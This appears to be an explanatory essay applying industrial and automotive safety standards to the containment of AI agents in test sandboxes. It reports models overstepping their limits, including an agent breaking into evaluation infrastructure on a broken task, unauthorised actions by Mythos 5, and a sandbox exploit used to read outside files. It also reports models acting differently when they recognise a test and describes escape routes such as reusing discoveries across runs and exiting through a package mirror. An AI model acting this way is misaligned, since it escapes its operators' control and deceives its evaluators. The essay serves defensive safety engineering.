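An average success rate of 1% per attempt can describe two different sandboxes. In the first, each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, so at least one of 310 attempts will almost certainly succeed. In the second, there is a 1% chance that the sandbox contains a flaw the model can exploit, in which case every attempt succeeds. The expected number of breaches is 3.1 for both, but the second sandbox has a 99% chance of no breaches and a 1% chance of 310. Sandboxes mostly fail systematically, so the second description is probably closer to the truth, in which case 3.1 is a poor forecast of the actual number of breaches.

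Agents can also reuse what they find. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of discovering a way through a single barrier, and every later attempt can use the discovery. The expected number of breaches in 310 attempts rises from 3.1 to about 215. Two independent barriers don't solve the problem. The table's figure of 0.031 breaches for two barriers comes from multiplying 1% by 1%, which assumes that the agent has to defeat both in the same attempt. An agent that keeps its progress can defeat one and then work on the other. If it has a 1% chance per attempt against each barrier in turn, the expected number is about 134.

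These are worst cases, because they assume that nobody notices or repairs anything and that every discovery reaches every later run. They show the value of single-use sandboxes and limits on communication between agents, which keep a discovery from reaching later runs. If the operator stops every run at the first breach and fixes the cause, there is one breach instead of 215.

The number of demands also varies over time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of an accidental misconfiguration. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. One broken task can therefore cause a burst of demands from a model that usually makes few.

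AISI's August report on unauthorised actions shows the same unevenness. Forkast, a news site, counts 19 such actions in 122 runs across seven models. All 19 occurred in 10 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The average across all seven models, about 8% of runs, would understate the risk in the next run of Mythos 5 and overstate it for the other six models combined.

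### Whether tests predict the demand rate

It is unclear whether the 3.1% is too high or too low for daily use. In most of the scenarios, a model could succeed only by escaping, which is seldom true of ordinary work, so the figure could be too high. But models increasingly recognise tests, so it could also be too low. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic therefore considers their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

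Anthropic has also looked for this awareness inside the model. In 43% of the transcripts from automated behavioural audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, according to the system card, the company's published report on the model. The share for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights the 43% figure but finds little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An engineer would need that estimate to correct the demand rate.

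Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore be due to models' awareness of being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

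Reducing demands on the barriers is still worthwhile. Demands are less frequent when a model rarely looks for a way out, and when it has a solvable task or a clear instruction to stop. But an operator can't put the measured rate into a formula and trust the answer. The principle of independence between layers applies better to software, because independence depends on how people built the environment, which they can inspect without knowing anything about the model's motives. The fixed failure rate is the part to abandon, along with the idea of giving a sandbox a SIL.

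### Zones, conduits and attack paths

Where malicious or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable, IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis and refers engineers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems.

IEC 62443 divides a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. Any communication between zones has to go through a conduit, a defined channel with its own protections. The owner assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and gives each one a target security level from 1 to 4, on a scale unrelated to RAND's. Level 1 protects against accidental or casual violations, and level 4 protects against deliberate attacks with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation.

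For a test environment, the operator would probably draw at least five zones: the sandboxes, the harness and its monitors, shared services such as a package mirror, the rest of the research cluster, and the internet. A similar drawing of OpenAI's environment would have shown a route out, through one conduit from the sandboxes to the mirror and another from the mirror to the internet. The operator would then have to set a target level for each conduit. Level 4 seems right for both, since the agents were skilled, persistent and numerous.

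The method was designed for factories, where the equipment and its connections change slowly. A research cluster may gain a new service in an afternoon. Software would have to continuously compare the zone map with actual traffic, or the map would soon be wrong.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, a carmaker first identifies what could go wrong for road users, then the threats that could cause it and the paths an attacker could follow. The carmaker then rates the impact and the feasibility of each path, and decides whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. Applying this method to a test runtime, with outsiders in place of road users, would correct a weakness in NIST's impact ratings, which tend to focus on harm to the operator's own system.

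One common method rates the feasibility of an attack by the time it takes, the expertise and equipment it requires, how much the attacker has to know about the system and how long the opportunity lasts. For a car thief, an attack path that takes an expert six months would rate as very hard. An AI agent changes most of these ratings because it has expertise, runs on the operator's computers, is already inside the system and can work as a thousand copies in parallel. The operator would have to rate every path again for each new model, and many paths would go from very hard to easy.

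The standard also requires a carmaker and its supplier to agree in writing which of them is responsible for each security activity. Such an agreement between Anthropic and Irregular would have had to state who closes the internet connection and who checks that it is closed.

### A safety case for a test environment

Carmakers also have guidance specific to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, describes the evidence needed to support an assurance argument for a vehicle's overall safety. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, makes such an argument its central requirement.

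UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The standard lists topics the argument has to cover but doesn't prescribe a type of sensor or a number of test miles. An independent assessor has to check the argument. The standard also requires indicators that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the product is in use.

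A short safety case for a test environment might start from the claim that no agent will affect any system outside the test network during 10,000 runs with a named model, harness and set of tasks. The claim would rest on premises like these:

| Premise | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The zone map shows every route out of the sandboxes | Traffic records and connection attempts from inside | A permitted service may forward traffic in an unexpected way |
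| The two barriers share no service, credential or software | A list of dependencies, and attacks on each barrier with the other switched off | Testers may overlook a dependency |
| Discoveries don't pass from one run to the next | Fresh images, and attempts to leave a message for a later run | A cache or log may carry the message |
| An automatic stop ends all runs before an agent past one barrier can defeat the other | Unannounced drills | A new model may work faster than the one in the drill |
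| **Weakest premise:** the model tries to leave in no more than 5% of runs | Results from a weakened sandbox | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |

The last premise is the weakest because its evidence comes from the behaviour of the model that the operator doesn't trust. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deceiving its evaluators could look harmless in a test and act differently after deployment. It wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness the model doesn't express. Such access would strengthen the premise, but not enough to make it safe to rely on.

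A red team can also produce evidence that doesn't depend on the model's inclinations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites an earlier sketch by Korbak and colleagues. In that sketch, a red team builds models that try to steal data, and the developer measures whether its safeguards stop them. The sketch still depends on the assumption that the red team brought out everything the model can do.

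A more cautious argument would drop the weakest premise and assume that the model tries to escape in every run. The example then has 10,000 demands. Two barriers with the 10% common-cause share would let through about 11 of them, and even fully independent barriers would let through one, so the case fails on its own figures. The operator could run fewer tests or move them to a physically separate network. With a separate network, the argument would rest mostly on the zone map and the separation, which people can inspect.

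The operator should list what it hasn't tested, whatever assumptions it makes. Singh and colleagues call this residual risk and include it in their formal description of a sandbox, along with the boundary, the monitors and the means of intervention. They list contact with people and untested combinations of delays as residual risks for a warehouse robot on a test stand. The first item on an agent's list would be undiscovered flaws.

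Anthropic already argues somewhat like this about its models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company uses its system card for Mythos 5.2 to maintain a list of eight numbered claims about misalignment risk and record how each new model affects them. The new model's greater abilities weakened two of the main claims, but Anthropic judged that its conclusions still held. Mowshowitz likes the format and thinks that frequent releases more or less require it, but he worries that the company could sustain an argument for too long by dismissing each small change. An assessor could guard against this by occasionally reviewing the whole argument as if no earlier version had passed.

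The indicators that UL 4600 requires would also help, provided the operator decides beforehand what each result would mean. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rates the event as low severity, which is reasonable as a rating of the damage. In a safety case, however, the event would count as a failed barrier, and the operator would have to find out whether the other barrier had the same flaw before starting another run.
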